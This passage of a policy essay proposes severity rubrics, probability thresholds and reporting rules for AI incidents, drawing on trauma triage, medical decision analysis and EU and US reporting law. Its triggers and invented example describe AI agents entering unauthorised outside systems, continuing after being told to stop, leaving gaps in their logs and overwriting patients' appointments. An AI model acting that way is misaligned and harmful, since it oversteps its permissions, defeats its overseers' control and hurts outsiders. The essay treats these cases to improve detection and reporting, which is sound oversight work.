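The American guideline for ambulance crews has moved towards signs they can check at the roadside. In its 2021 revision, Newgard's panel replaced a total score on a coma scale with the simpler question of whether the patient can follow commands. It also added a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure, which a paramedic can check by comparing two numbers. The panel changed "pelvic fractures" to "suspected pelvic fracture" because crews can't take X-rays in an ambulance. Its statistical test for a new criterion was, roughly, whether meeting it at least doubled the odds of a serious injury.

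Nobody has comparable statistics for AI failures, so any list of triggers starts as informed guesswork. These five would be reasonable:

- The system has entered an outside system that nobody authorised it to use.
- Logs are missing or altered for a period when the system was active.
- Someone without permission may have copied a model's weights.
- The system went on acting after staff told it to stop.
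- The system gave wrong output to people who rely on it for decisions about health, money or liberty.

Staff can usually check each of these within an hour, without knowing why the system acted as it did or whether anyone was harmed. By contrast, California's category for deceptive models requires staff to judge the model's purpose and catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, the first trigger would have required someone to check that day whether agents had reached another company's servers.

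In most cases, a trigger should only require staff to call in the second rater and estimate probabilities within six hours. For a few events, the company should send the warning at once. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation is justified before anyone has confirmed harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A theft of model weights can meet all three. It meets the third because the developer sees the copying but not what the thief does next.

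### One incident, two endings

In this invented example, a company rents out an AI agent that maintains websites. Its rubric has four levels, and a higher level means a more severe incident, unlike in the pharmacy's rubric.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No harm outside the company |
| 2 | Limited harm that someone can undo |
| 3 | Serious harm to people or organisations outside |
| 4 | Severe harm on a large scale, or serious harm that nobody can undo |

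The company sends an early warning if levels 3 and 4 together reach 10%. One morning an alert shows that the agent has logged in to a server that belongs to none of the company's customers. Forty minutes of the agent's log are missing. Nobody has reported any harm.

By hour 6 the team's best guess is that a customer forgot to register a test machine. The team puts the probability that the incident is level 1 at 60%, and gives 25%, 12% and 3% to the other levels. By hour 72 it has learned that the server belongs to a firm that runs appointment systems for clinics, but it still doesn't know what the agent did in the missing 40 minutes.

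| Time | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Most likely label | Levels 3 and 4 together | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% | 1 | 15% | Send |
| Hour 72 | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 2 | 30% | Update |
| Day 15, false alarm | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0% | 2 | 5% | Withdraw |
| Day 15, serious incident | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 3 | 90% | Follow with a full report |

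If the company reported only incidents whose most likely label was 3 or 4, it would report nothing at hour 6 or hour 72. Using the average level instead wouldn't help, since it is about 1.6 at hour 6 and 2.1 at hour 72. As in the cost model, each label would have fitted the evidence, and the company would have reported nothing because of its reporting rule.

Suppose a backup of the log later shows that the agent only read some settings. The company withdraws its warning, after it and the authority have each spent a few hours on the report. If the backup shows instead that the agent overwrote patients' appointments and some patients missed their treatment, the warning at hour 6 gave the authority more than 14 extra days to alert the clinics. Under the most-likely-label rule, it might have heard nothing until day 15.

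Raising an alarm that turns out to be false was still the correct decision if the estimate behind it was sound. Of 100 incidents that a team rightly gives a 15% chance of being serious, about 85 will turn out not to be. If a manager criticises staff for each of these false alarms, staff will soon start giving estimates of 5% instead.

### Where the 10% comes from

Doctors use the same kind of threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who takes a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive prostate cancer exceeds 10%. She accepts ten biopsies, nine of them unneeded, to find one such cancer, so she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

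For early warnings, let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra harm done when a serious incident goes without a warning. If the probability that the incident is serious is p, silence costs p × M on average and a warning costs (1 − p) × A. The company should therefore warn when

p ≥ A / (A + M)

If M is nine times A, the threshold is 1/10. At hour 6 in the example, warning about 100 similar incidents would produce 85 false alarms. Staying silent would do more harm, because the company would miss 15 serious incidents, which are as harmful as 135 false alarms. By day 15 of the harmless ending, keeping 100 such warnings open would mean 95 false alarms, which is more harmful than missing 5 serious incidents, equivalent to 45 false alarms.

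| Threshold | A missed serious incident is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Hour 6 (15%) | Hour 72 (30%) | Day 15, false alarm (5%) | Day 15, serious incident (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | Warn | Warn | Keep the warning open | Warn |
| 10% | 9 | Warn | Warn | Withdraw | Warn |
| 40% | 1.5 | Silence | Silence | Silence | First warning |

At 2%, the company would keep the authority on alert over an incident it thinks is almost certainly minor, while at 40% it would say nothing during the days when a warning could help most.

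The right threshold depends on what people will do in response to the warning. Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold of 2% or 3% hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. A confidential form of a few lines is more like the skin biopsy. A public announcement that leads clinics to shut down their systems does more damage if it is wrong, so a company could reasonably use a threshold of 10% for warning the authority and 40% for warning the public.

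Nobody has measured the factor of nine for AI incidents. It is a judgement about how much preventing harm to others is worth relative to a false alarm, so a board or a regulator should make it before an incident, not the team that caused the problem. The factor must also include harm to outsiders. The cut-off in the earlier cost model includes only the organisation's own losses, and a company that used its expected fines as M would again report only when doing so was in its financial interest.

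A result below 10% doesn't cancel a legal duty either, and the GDPR's low threshold can include risks at level 2.

The same factor can help a company decide which triggers to keep. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* calculated how different criteria for alerting the trauma team would have performed at a Swiss trauma centre. Dropping the criterion for car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 unneeded alarms and missed eight additional serious injuries, or 32 alarms avoided for each miss. Tightening the criterion for the coma score would have avoided only 28 alarms and missed nine additional injuries, or about three alarms avoided for each miss. A centre that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should make the first change and reject the second. After a few hundred incidents, AI developers could make the same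 calculation for their own triggers.

### How well people estimate probabilities in a crisis

How well the 10% rule works depends on how accurate the estimates are, and no study has examined estimates made during AI incidents. The closest evidence comes from epidemics, in which experts also had to judge a growing problem from poor data.

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020. The group's central forecasts of US deaths by the end of the year ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000, and the actual number was 336,802. But on 16 March, when the US outbreak was still small, the group had already put a 45% probability on more than 250,000 deaths. Anyone who planned for the central forecast would have prepared for too few deaths, while a rule based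 on the probability of a very bad outcome would have triggered an alarm at almost any sensible threshold. The worked example also combines a low best guess with a substantial chance of something much worse.

That result comes from averaging about 19 experts a week, and individuals do less well. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts in April 2020 for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. Depending on the question, only 36% to 57% of the experts gave a range that did. Members of the public were far more overconfident, and only 8% to 20% of their ranges contained the true figure. A single engineer who is 95% sure that an incident is minor should probably be less sure, and under a 10% rule that can decide whether the company sends a warning.

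Experts may also underestimate the chance of very large events. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The specialists tended to overestimate the risk of flare-ups of at least two cases and underestimate the risk of at least 20, although their forecasts scored better at the higher threshold. For January 2020, they gave the district of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. There were few large flare-ups to predict, so the study is weak evidence of a general bias, but it is a good reason to forbid an estimate of zero for levels 3 and 4 until someone has evidence that rules them out.

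Munday and colleagues' method would suit an incident team. Each expert spread 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, over the possible numbers of cases. Five people could do this separately for four severity levels in a few minutes, then average their results. The chips are too coarse for a 2% threshold but would work for a 10% one.

Studies of time pressure give mixed results. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, found that people in a hurry judged probabilities less accurately and placed them closer to the middle of the scale. That shift would make people overestimate a true probability of 3%, so under a 10% rule it would cause more false alarms than misses. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, a simulation study with nurses, found that time pressure had no significant overall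 effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, although it made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* reports that people were 46% more confident in their answers under low time pressure than under high.

So these experiments show little sign that haste alone makes people underestimate danger. But the participants, unlike an incident team, didn't have to call a lawyer or face a regulator if they gave a high figure. Those consequences could lead a team to give lower estimates even if the deadline doesn't.

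A company that keeps its estimates can later compare them with the outcomes. Staff need to make accurate estimates as well as rank incidents correctly. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions someone divides by ten. The predictions still rank patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer gets an estimate of 4% and declines the biopsy.

### Reviews, downgrades and a second rater

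A provisional rating needs a scheduled review, or it can stay provisional indefinitely. The company in the example might review its rating after 24 hours, after 72 hours and then weekly, as well as whenever decisive evidence arrives, such as the backup of the log. If a review isn't done on time, the company should send the early warning by default. Otherwise a team could avoid reporting by leaving the case "under assessment".

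Overrating an incident at first does less harm if a review can soon lower the rating. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that emergency departments may show relatively high over-triage where rapid scans or other tests allow staff to downgrade patients soon afterwards. A company with complete logs can likewise correct a false alarm quickly, but a company without them will take longer.

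Downgrades should require written reasons because staff usually have more to gain from a low label than from a high one. Two sentences are enough to state what the team has learned since the last rating and what finding would reverse the change. Progress with repairs isn't a good reason to downgrade. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes how Facebook graded failures in its data centres on three levels. The level recorded the worst point of an incident, and engineers never lowered it as the fix progressed. Under the proposed rubric, staff may downgrade an incident because they find that the agent read nothing but settings, but not because they have switched the agent off.

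If lowering a label is more work than raising it, staff may avoid high labels from the start. The company can reduce this risk by requiring only a short explanation for lowering a label and by not counting high provisional ratings against a team.

The second rater should have the same evidence as the product team, write down her probabilities before seeing the team's, and report to a different manager. If the team says 5% and she says 25%, the average is 15% and the company sends a warning. A disagreement of this size wouldn't be alarming, because the two experts in MIT's pilot study agreed only fairly well on severity.

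Some evidence suggests that operators rate their systems' failures as less severe than outsiders do. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, compared operators' and users' reports of failures in online services. Operators rated most failures as low in severity, while the number of user reports suggested medium severity. The comparison is weak because the researchers scaled each user-based score against the service's other failures, so "medium" doesn't mean the same on both scales. Outsiders can also be slower to notice a failure. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its engineers were investigating from 04:06 UTC, but users reported nothing at first because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the US. The second rater therefore needs access to internal logs and can't rely on complaints. She works for the same company, so she is a check on the product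 team but not on the company's own interest in staying silent.

Even a good rubric tends to lose some of its effect over time. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. When ambulance services adopted new criteria in 2015, under-triage immediately fell by 15%, without a matching rise in over-triage. Over the next five years, it rose again by 2.4% a year. The researchers suspect that paramedics went back to trusting their impressions as the effect of the training faded, and they recommend regular audits and feedback. Over the whole period, 63.5% of severely injured patients went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre, though some of them made their own way there or lived too far from a trauma centre.

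A company would also need audits to find serious incidents that staff rated low, so someone has to re-examine a random sample of low-rated incidents every year.

| Step | Existing practice | Untested for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for harm and confidence | Researchers use them when they classify past incidents | Use by staff in the first hours |
| Observable triggers | Ambulance crews use them, and researchers have compared them with patients' outcomes | The five triggers listed above |
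| Probability threshold | Doctors use it for tests and treatments | The 10% figure, and any use for early warnings |
| Provisional rating with a review time | The nuclear event scale allows provisional ratings | Fixed review times, with a warning by default |
| Written reasons for downgrades | Facebook had a stricter rule against downgrades for repairs | Any effect on the accuracy of labels |
| Second rater | Two people classify each case in some research on AI incidents | Any effect on underclassification |

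### Invented precision

An estimate of 15% at hour 6 looks more exact than it is, and a different team might have said 11% or 30%. Much of this imprecision doesn't affect the decision, because the company sends the warning at any figure above 10%. A label alone doesn't avoid the problem, since an engineer who writes "level 1" has also judged how likely the other levels are, and nobody can check that judgement. Words such as "unlikely" are no better if one colleague takes them to mean 2% and another 30%.

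The objection is stronger near the threshold, where a manager can lower an estimate from 11% to 9% and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. An auditor could look for estimates that cluster at 8% and 9%, much as the English health inspectorate looked for ambulance response times just under eight minutes.

### Written estimates in court

Company lawyers have good reason to dislike this rubric. If a company estimates a 15% chance of serious harm, sends no warning and people are then hurt, the estimate will be the victims' best evidence against the company. The rubric is meant to expose such failures to warn, but the company might respond by recording a lower estimate, such as 9%, or none at all.

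Writing nothing down protects a company less than it might expect. In the Australian pathology case, the court used agreed facts to work out what the company had reason to suspect on 2 March 2022, and didn't need a written probability. In the US, the SEC criticised Flagstar because its procedures didn't cover how to record a decision on materiality. A company that recorded a probability of 6% for an incident, explained why and scheduled a review would have been better placed than either to show that an early error was honest.

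That defence works best before a regulator who understands that events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. A jury that has just heard from the victims may see only that the company knew of a risk and kept quiet. A company could have its lawyers commission the estimates in the hope of keeping them confidential, but then auditors and later investigators might not have access to them either. The company can't solve this alone, because only the law can limit how courts use such estimates. Under NIS2, the act of notifying doesn't increase a firm's liability, but that protection doesn't cover an internal estimate that led to no notification.

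### Alarm fatigue

If most early warnings turn out to be false alarms, the people who receive them may stop reading them, as in the "crying wolf" model of bank reports. Including a probability in each warning helps, because an authority that receives 50 warnings in one day can start with those at 60% and leave those at 11% until later.

The rule also limits false alarms. The company sends a warning only when staff estimate at least a 10% chance that an incident is serious, so over many warnings at least one in ten should prove serious. If only one in 50 does, staff are estimating too high, and the company can correct their estimates without changing the threshold.

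Inside the company, the triggers have to keep the workload down. A team that had to estimate four probabilities for each of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's coding agents would soon copy its estimates from the previous alert.

Harm that never stops is a harder case. Gomez and colleagues point out that psychological harm among chatbot users, spread over many countries, would permanently meet some of their criteria for escalation, so those criteria wouldn't help anyone spot a new problem. They propose that developers measure the normal rate and escalate when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. If 0.07% of users show signs of a mental health crisis in a normal week, a company might set its trigger at 0.1%. This wouldn't show whether the normal rate was acceptable, and developers would at first set their own baselines.

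### Worst-case labels

Labelling each incident by the worst outcome that staff can't rule out would be simpler, but it would give level 4 to almost any incident in which an agent had reached an outside system and lost part of its log. The incident in the example would be level 4 at both hour 6 and hour 72. This method needs no estimates and leaves little room for wishful thinking, but once most incidents are level 4, the label no longer helps staff decide which to handle first. In the proposed rubric, the worst credible outcome goes into the entry for potential harm, the label stays at 1 or 2, and the warning depends on the probabilities.

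The 10% rule has the opposite weakness, because it treats a 10% chance of level 3 and a 10% chance of level 4 alike. A company could add a lower threshold of 2% for level 4 alone if it thinks missing a disaster is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The 3% estimate at hour 6 would then have triggered a warning by itself. But the Ebola experts tended to underestimate the chance of the largest flare-ups, and if an incident team does the same with disasters, its estimate may never reach 2%. Triggers that staff can observe, such as stolen weights or an agent that ignores an order to stop, are probably a better safeguard for level 4.

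## Which reporting rules would make a low first label less attractive?

A company can adopt a good severity rubric and still ignore it, because it decides for itself whether to send a warning. Lawmakers can change what the company gains from a low label, though they can't judge the incident for it. In the cost model, an organisation reports when the chance that an incident is reportable exceeds R/(qF). A law can therefore make reporting less burdensome (lower R), make omissions easier to discover (raise q) or increase the penalty for them (raise F). It can also specify what a company must do when it can't tell how serious an incident is.

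### A first report that costs little

An early warning makes the first report less burdensome, and in the cost model a report is worth sending if its burden is low enough, even when the incident is probably minor. A shorter form removes only part of the burden, because companies probably worry less about staff time than about lawsuits, publicity and the authority's questions. First reports under the GDPR are already brief. Hickman, a lawyer quoted in White & Case (2026), expects an extra day to make very little difference, because companies will still send a high-level report first and the details later.

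Protecting companies that report may therefore matter more than brevity. Under NIS2, notifying must not increase a company's liability. A stronger rule would stop courts and authorities from using an early warning against a company that sent it in good faith and later downgraded the incident. The company would still have to answer for the poor security or careless testing that caused the incident, since otherwise it could gain immunity by reporting. However, victims who sue would lose a useful document. There seems to be no study of whether such protection raises first labels, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

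Under NIS2, an incident with a low label triggers no warning. An AI law could instead tie the warning to something staff can see at once, such as an AI agent inside another company's system.

Early warnings also create a lot of paperwork. Under the EU's old scheme for reporting payment incidents, more than a quarter of the reported incidents turned out not to be major, and many follow-up reports added nothing. A law could require a follow-up only when the facts or the severity label change, and a final report by a fixed date.

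### A deadline the company can't postpone

Under a determination trigger, a company can gain time by not deciding. An outer limit would prevent this if it ran from an event the company can't delay. If the SEC had required a filing within four business days of the finding or 14 calendar days of the company learning of the incident, whichever came first, four of the eight companies that gave full dates in their 2026 filings (AdaptHealth, Bitcoin Depot, Navient and Stryker) would have had to file earlier than they did. Unlike DORA's 24-hour limit, this limit would have to apply whatever label the incident has when the limit is reached.

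The drawback is that some companies will report with few facts. That is acceptable in a confidential report to an authority, but a public filing may mislead investors, as Erik Gerding of the SEC warned in 2024. A 14-day limit for informing investors would work best if the company could file under a heading that doesn't classify the incident as material or immaterial.

A pure awareness trigger, as in the GDPR, needs no outer limit, but it gives managers a reason not to look.

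### Penalties for not looking

A large enough fine for inadequate investigation removes that reason. In the earlier example of the polluting plant, staying ignorant saved the owner at least €200,000 and carried a one-in-five chance of being caught. An extra fine would therefore have to exceed €1 million to make the owner investigate, even if doing so were free.

Australia's maximum fine for failing to investigate an attack properly is now more than twenty times what it was when Medlab's computers were attacked. There has been only one case so far, which is too few to tell whether other companies now investigate more thoroughly.

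Any investigation looks inadequate once stolen data has appeared on the dark web, so a court may punish a decision that was reasonable at the time. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a few specific steps that an outsider can check, such as keeping logs for a minimum period and explaining in writing why staff did not examine an affected computer. Medlab's firewalls kept logs of only one hour of activity, and a rule on logs would have helped more there than a general duty to be thorough.

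Audits of incidents below the reporting threshold address a different failure, where the company has the facts but rates the incident too low. Suppose a developer logs 2,000 low-rated incidents in a year, 20 of which are actually serious. An auditor who checks 100 at random has a 36% chance of finding none of the 20, and one who checks 300 has a 4% chance. Auditors can do better than random sampling by choosing incidents where logs are missing or the AI had access to outside systems.

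The best evidence for audits comes from the Italian banks that filed more reports after inspections, and the additional reports weren't all of poor quality. An audit of AI incidents would be more expensive, because the auditor needs staff who can understand an agent's transcripts and the developer's permission to read them. The audit would also depend on the company's own records of incidents it didn't report, which the GDPR requires but the Illinois law doesn't.

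### Learning and punishment in separate systems

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system for AI into seven choices:

- its goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable for them
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents
- whether it covers hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
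- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information, ordering an audit or taking action against the company

Wei and Heim compared nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and concluded that few reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Companies won't volunteer information to a regulator that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government might need several systems, each with one goal.

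For severity labels, this would mean that companies send early warnings to a body that cannot impose fines, and full reports of serious incidents to one that can. A company would then risk less by sharing a case whose severity is uncertain. But it might also report a serious case only to the body that cannot fine it, so the early warning must not replace the mandatory report. The case studies that Wei and Heim draw on show that such arrangements exist, but not how much they change the severity labels companies first assign.

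Confidential filing would also make a low first label less attractive, because it avoids publicity. Block found that smaller companies' share prices fell around public filings, and such a company should lose much less by reporting confidentially.

Secrecy also makes a low label safer for the company, because fewer people can challenge it. It can hide a late report too, as OpenAI's undated report to the European Commission about the German wiki showed. Authorities could solve much of this by publishing, some months later, the dates of the first alert, each change of label and the report. These dates wouldn't help an attacker, and researchers could use them to calculate how often companies raise or lower an incident's severity label.

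### Near misses and the people who notice them

A duty to report near misses would take away the easiest argument for a low label, which is that nobody was hurt. It would also cover most of the AI agent incidents of 2026.

Aviation shows that such reporting can be nearly complete. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the reporting systems of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% filed by others. But hardly anyone blames an airline for these collisions. A developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's server has far more to lose, so the 91% rate is a poor guide to how many incidents AI developers would report.

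Too many reports would be a bigger problem with near misses than with early warnings, because a loose definition of a near miss could turn many routine alerts, such as those from OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, into reports. A law could require prompt reports of a short list of events, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, and a quarterly summary of the rest.

The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport employees. Wei and Heim suggest that AI incident reporting could follow a similar approach. They also cite a study of an emergency department where staff identified most new incidents but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

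Wei and Heim leave out whistleblowing, which matters most when a company's own logs hold the only evidence. In the cost model, if a report costs €200,000, the penalty is €2 million and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery from 25% to 50%, the cut-off falls from 40% to 20%. Insiders exposed false records at English ambulance trusts, and Reuters relied on insiders for its story about the wiki.

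Whistleblowers can only reveal what somebody in the company knows, so they are little help against honest errors or logs that nobody has read. Legal protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. Even in California and Illinois, it may not cover the engineer who chose the first label, and New York's law includes no such protection. Companies will object that a disgruntled employee can present an ordinary disagreement over severity as a cover-up. That is a good reason to have a confidential channel to an authority that can look at the evidence first.

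| Rule | Way of avoiding a report that it mainly closes | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Low label, if the trigger doesn't depend on severity | Downgrades in the EU payment scheme, which show that firms will report before they are sure | Many false alarms |
| Awareness trigger or outer limit | Delayed label | Long gaps before findings of materiality | Few facts, and a reason not to look |
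| Good-faith protection | Low label | None measured | Victims lose evidence |
| Confidential filing | Low label | Falls in share prices after public filings | Outsiders can't check the label |
| Near-miss duty | Low label based on luck | Wildlife reports in aviation, a much easier case | Volume |
| Audits below the threshold | Low label, or one incident split into several | Inspections of Italian banks | Expensive, and dependent on the company's files |
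| Penalties for poor investigation | Failure to investigate | One Australian judgment | Hindsight |
| Whistleblower channels | Deliberate low label or delay | English ambulance trusts | No help with honest errors |

No single rule closes all four routes. Combining an awareness trigger with a penalty for poor investigation comes closest, because each makes up for the other's main weakness.

### The Digital Omnibus raises the threshold

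In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the opposite approach for personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, would extend the GDPR's deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to result in a high risk.

LexBlog (2025) compares the old and new wording, which also differ in what a controller must do when it is unsure of the risk. Today a controller must notify *unless* a risk is *unlikely*, so it has to report when it can't tell. Under the proposal it would have to notify only if a high risk is *likely*, so it could choose not to report when it can't tell.

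In the invented pharmacy example, the lawyer knew on Friday morning that customers' names and addresses had leaked, but not whether prescriptions had. The present rule required her to report. Under the proposed rule, she could argue that a high risk wasn't yet likely, and the authority might have heard nothing until the forensic firm found the prescriptions a week later. The extra day would have ended on Saturday, too early to help her judge any better.

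The higher threshold would also give each report greater consequences for the company. At present a controller can notify the authority of a breach without conceding that the risk is high, and it must tell the people concerned only if the risk is high. If both duties start at high risk, a company that reports to the authority will usually have to write to its customers as well. For the pharmacy that could mean up to 400,000 letters, which is a strong reason to settle on "medium".

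The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, nevertheless supported both changes. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, they thought the changes would reduce paperwork without compromising data protection. Their view deserves weight because they know what the present notifications contain, though they can't know as much about the breaches that companies would stop reporting.

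In the Council of the EU's June note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency explains that every earlier compromise text had combined the high-risk threshold with a 72-hour deadline, so that authorities would hear sooner about leaks of highly sensitive data. The presidency then moved to 96 hours because several member states wanted more simplification. It doesn't discuss whether the 72-hour deadline had made first assessments less accurate.

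The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 includes both the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Cornelißen reports that Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets.

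Parliament has no agreed view on either change and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its members are less keen on loosening the GDPR. Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a draft from the civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the proposed relaxations. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a later joint draft with the industry committee that largely kept the first draft's safeguards on individuals' rights and automated decisions. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS, the campaign site that publishes the *Data Privacy Ranking*.

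If the Council's version becomes law, notifications will almost certainly fall, but researchers won't be able to use the fall to measure the effect of a longer deadline, because the threshold will change on the same day. They would learn much more if Parliament accepted 96 hours and kept the present threshold.

### The case for fewer reports

An authority that receives reports of every breach can still miss high-risk ones if it can't examine them all. Suppose that companies have 1,000 breaches that carry some risk, 100 of which carry a high risk. Under the present threshold, the authority receives reports of all 1,000. If it has the staff to examine only 300 and picks them at random, it will find about 30 of the 100 high-risk breaches.

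Now suppose companies report only the breaches they rate as high-risk. They recognise 80 of the 100 serious breaches and wrongly include 45 others. The authority can examine all 125 reports, so it finds all 80. The higher threshold does better in this example, even though 20 serious breaches go unreported.

This advantage disappears if the authority can sort the 1,000 reports well enough to get more than 80 of the serious ones into its 300. The lower threshold is then better, and the common notification form in the Omnibus should make sorting easier. The advantage also disappears if companies lean towards low labels and recognise only 25 of the 100 serious incidents, which leaves the authority worse off than when it picked at random. The authority would have trouble noticing this, because the queue gets shorter whether companies have become safer or less candid.

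The workload is also smaller than talk of a flood of reports suggests. Spending one hour on each of the latest year's roughly 162,000 notifications would occupy about 100 full-time officials across Europe, 25 of them in the Netherlands. An hour is enough to sort a report but not to investigate it, and small authorities may not have even that much time.

Companies have a better argument when they object to the time reporting takes. The European Commission estimates that each report takes 12 hours, so a company that has to notify five authorities would spend 60 hours reporting, many of them while the same few people are trying to get an intruder out. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement, calls for one harmonised mechanism in place of 27 contact points, so that companies can concentrate on containing the incident and protecting users.

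A single form would meet this complaint without raising any threshold. It would also make reporting less work, which would give organisations less reason to choose a low severity label. The Council has taken up only part of the idea. The Brussels Times reported that it replaced the Commission's single EU entry point with one in each member state. Each national entry point would take reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and other EU laws, so a company in one country might file only once, but a company active in ten could still have to deal with several entry points, depending on how well the promised rules for cross-border incidents work.

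### OpenAI's request to California

AI developers, by contrast, face reporting thresholds so high that almost nothing qualifies. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and it had supported the bill only after the governor signed it.

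OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

This definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents used stolen credentials to reach private data. It probably wouldn't have covered the German wiki, which anyone could edit. In both cases a developer could apply the definition using its own logs, without tracing an injury or working out what the model intended. Because the definition includes the word "could", it also covers near misses. Mandatory monitoring would make it harder for a developer to remain ignorant, although as The Next Web describes the request, the developer would still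 judge severity itself.

The legislature was in the last days of its session, and neither Governor Gavin Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, replied to Politico's questions about the request. The state has to revisit the law every year, so it will have another chance to consider the proposal. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

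The main objection is the burden on smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the staff and technology needed for monitoring could become a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb such costs. Limiting the rule to developers with the largest training runs or revenues would avoid much of the problem, but it would miss small companies whose agents are just as able to break into other people's systems.

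OpenAI hopes that similar state laws will eventually become a national standard. But in August, Congress was deadlocked and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. He expects the opportunity to come in early 2027, when the new Congress meets. By then the 72-hour reporting duties in New York and Illinois will have just begun.
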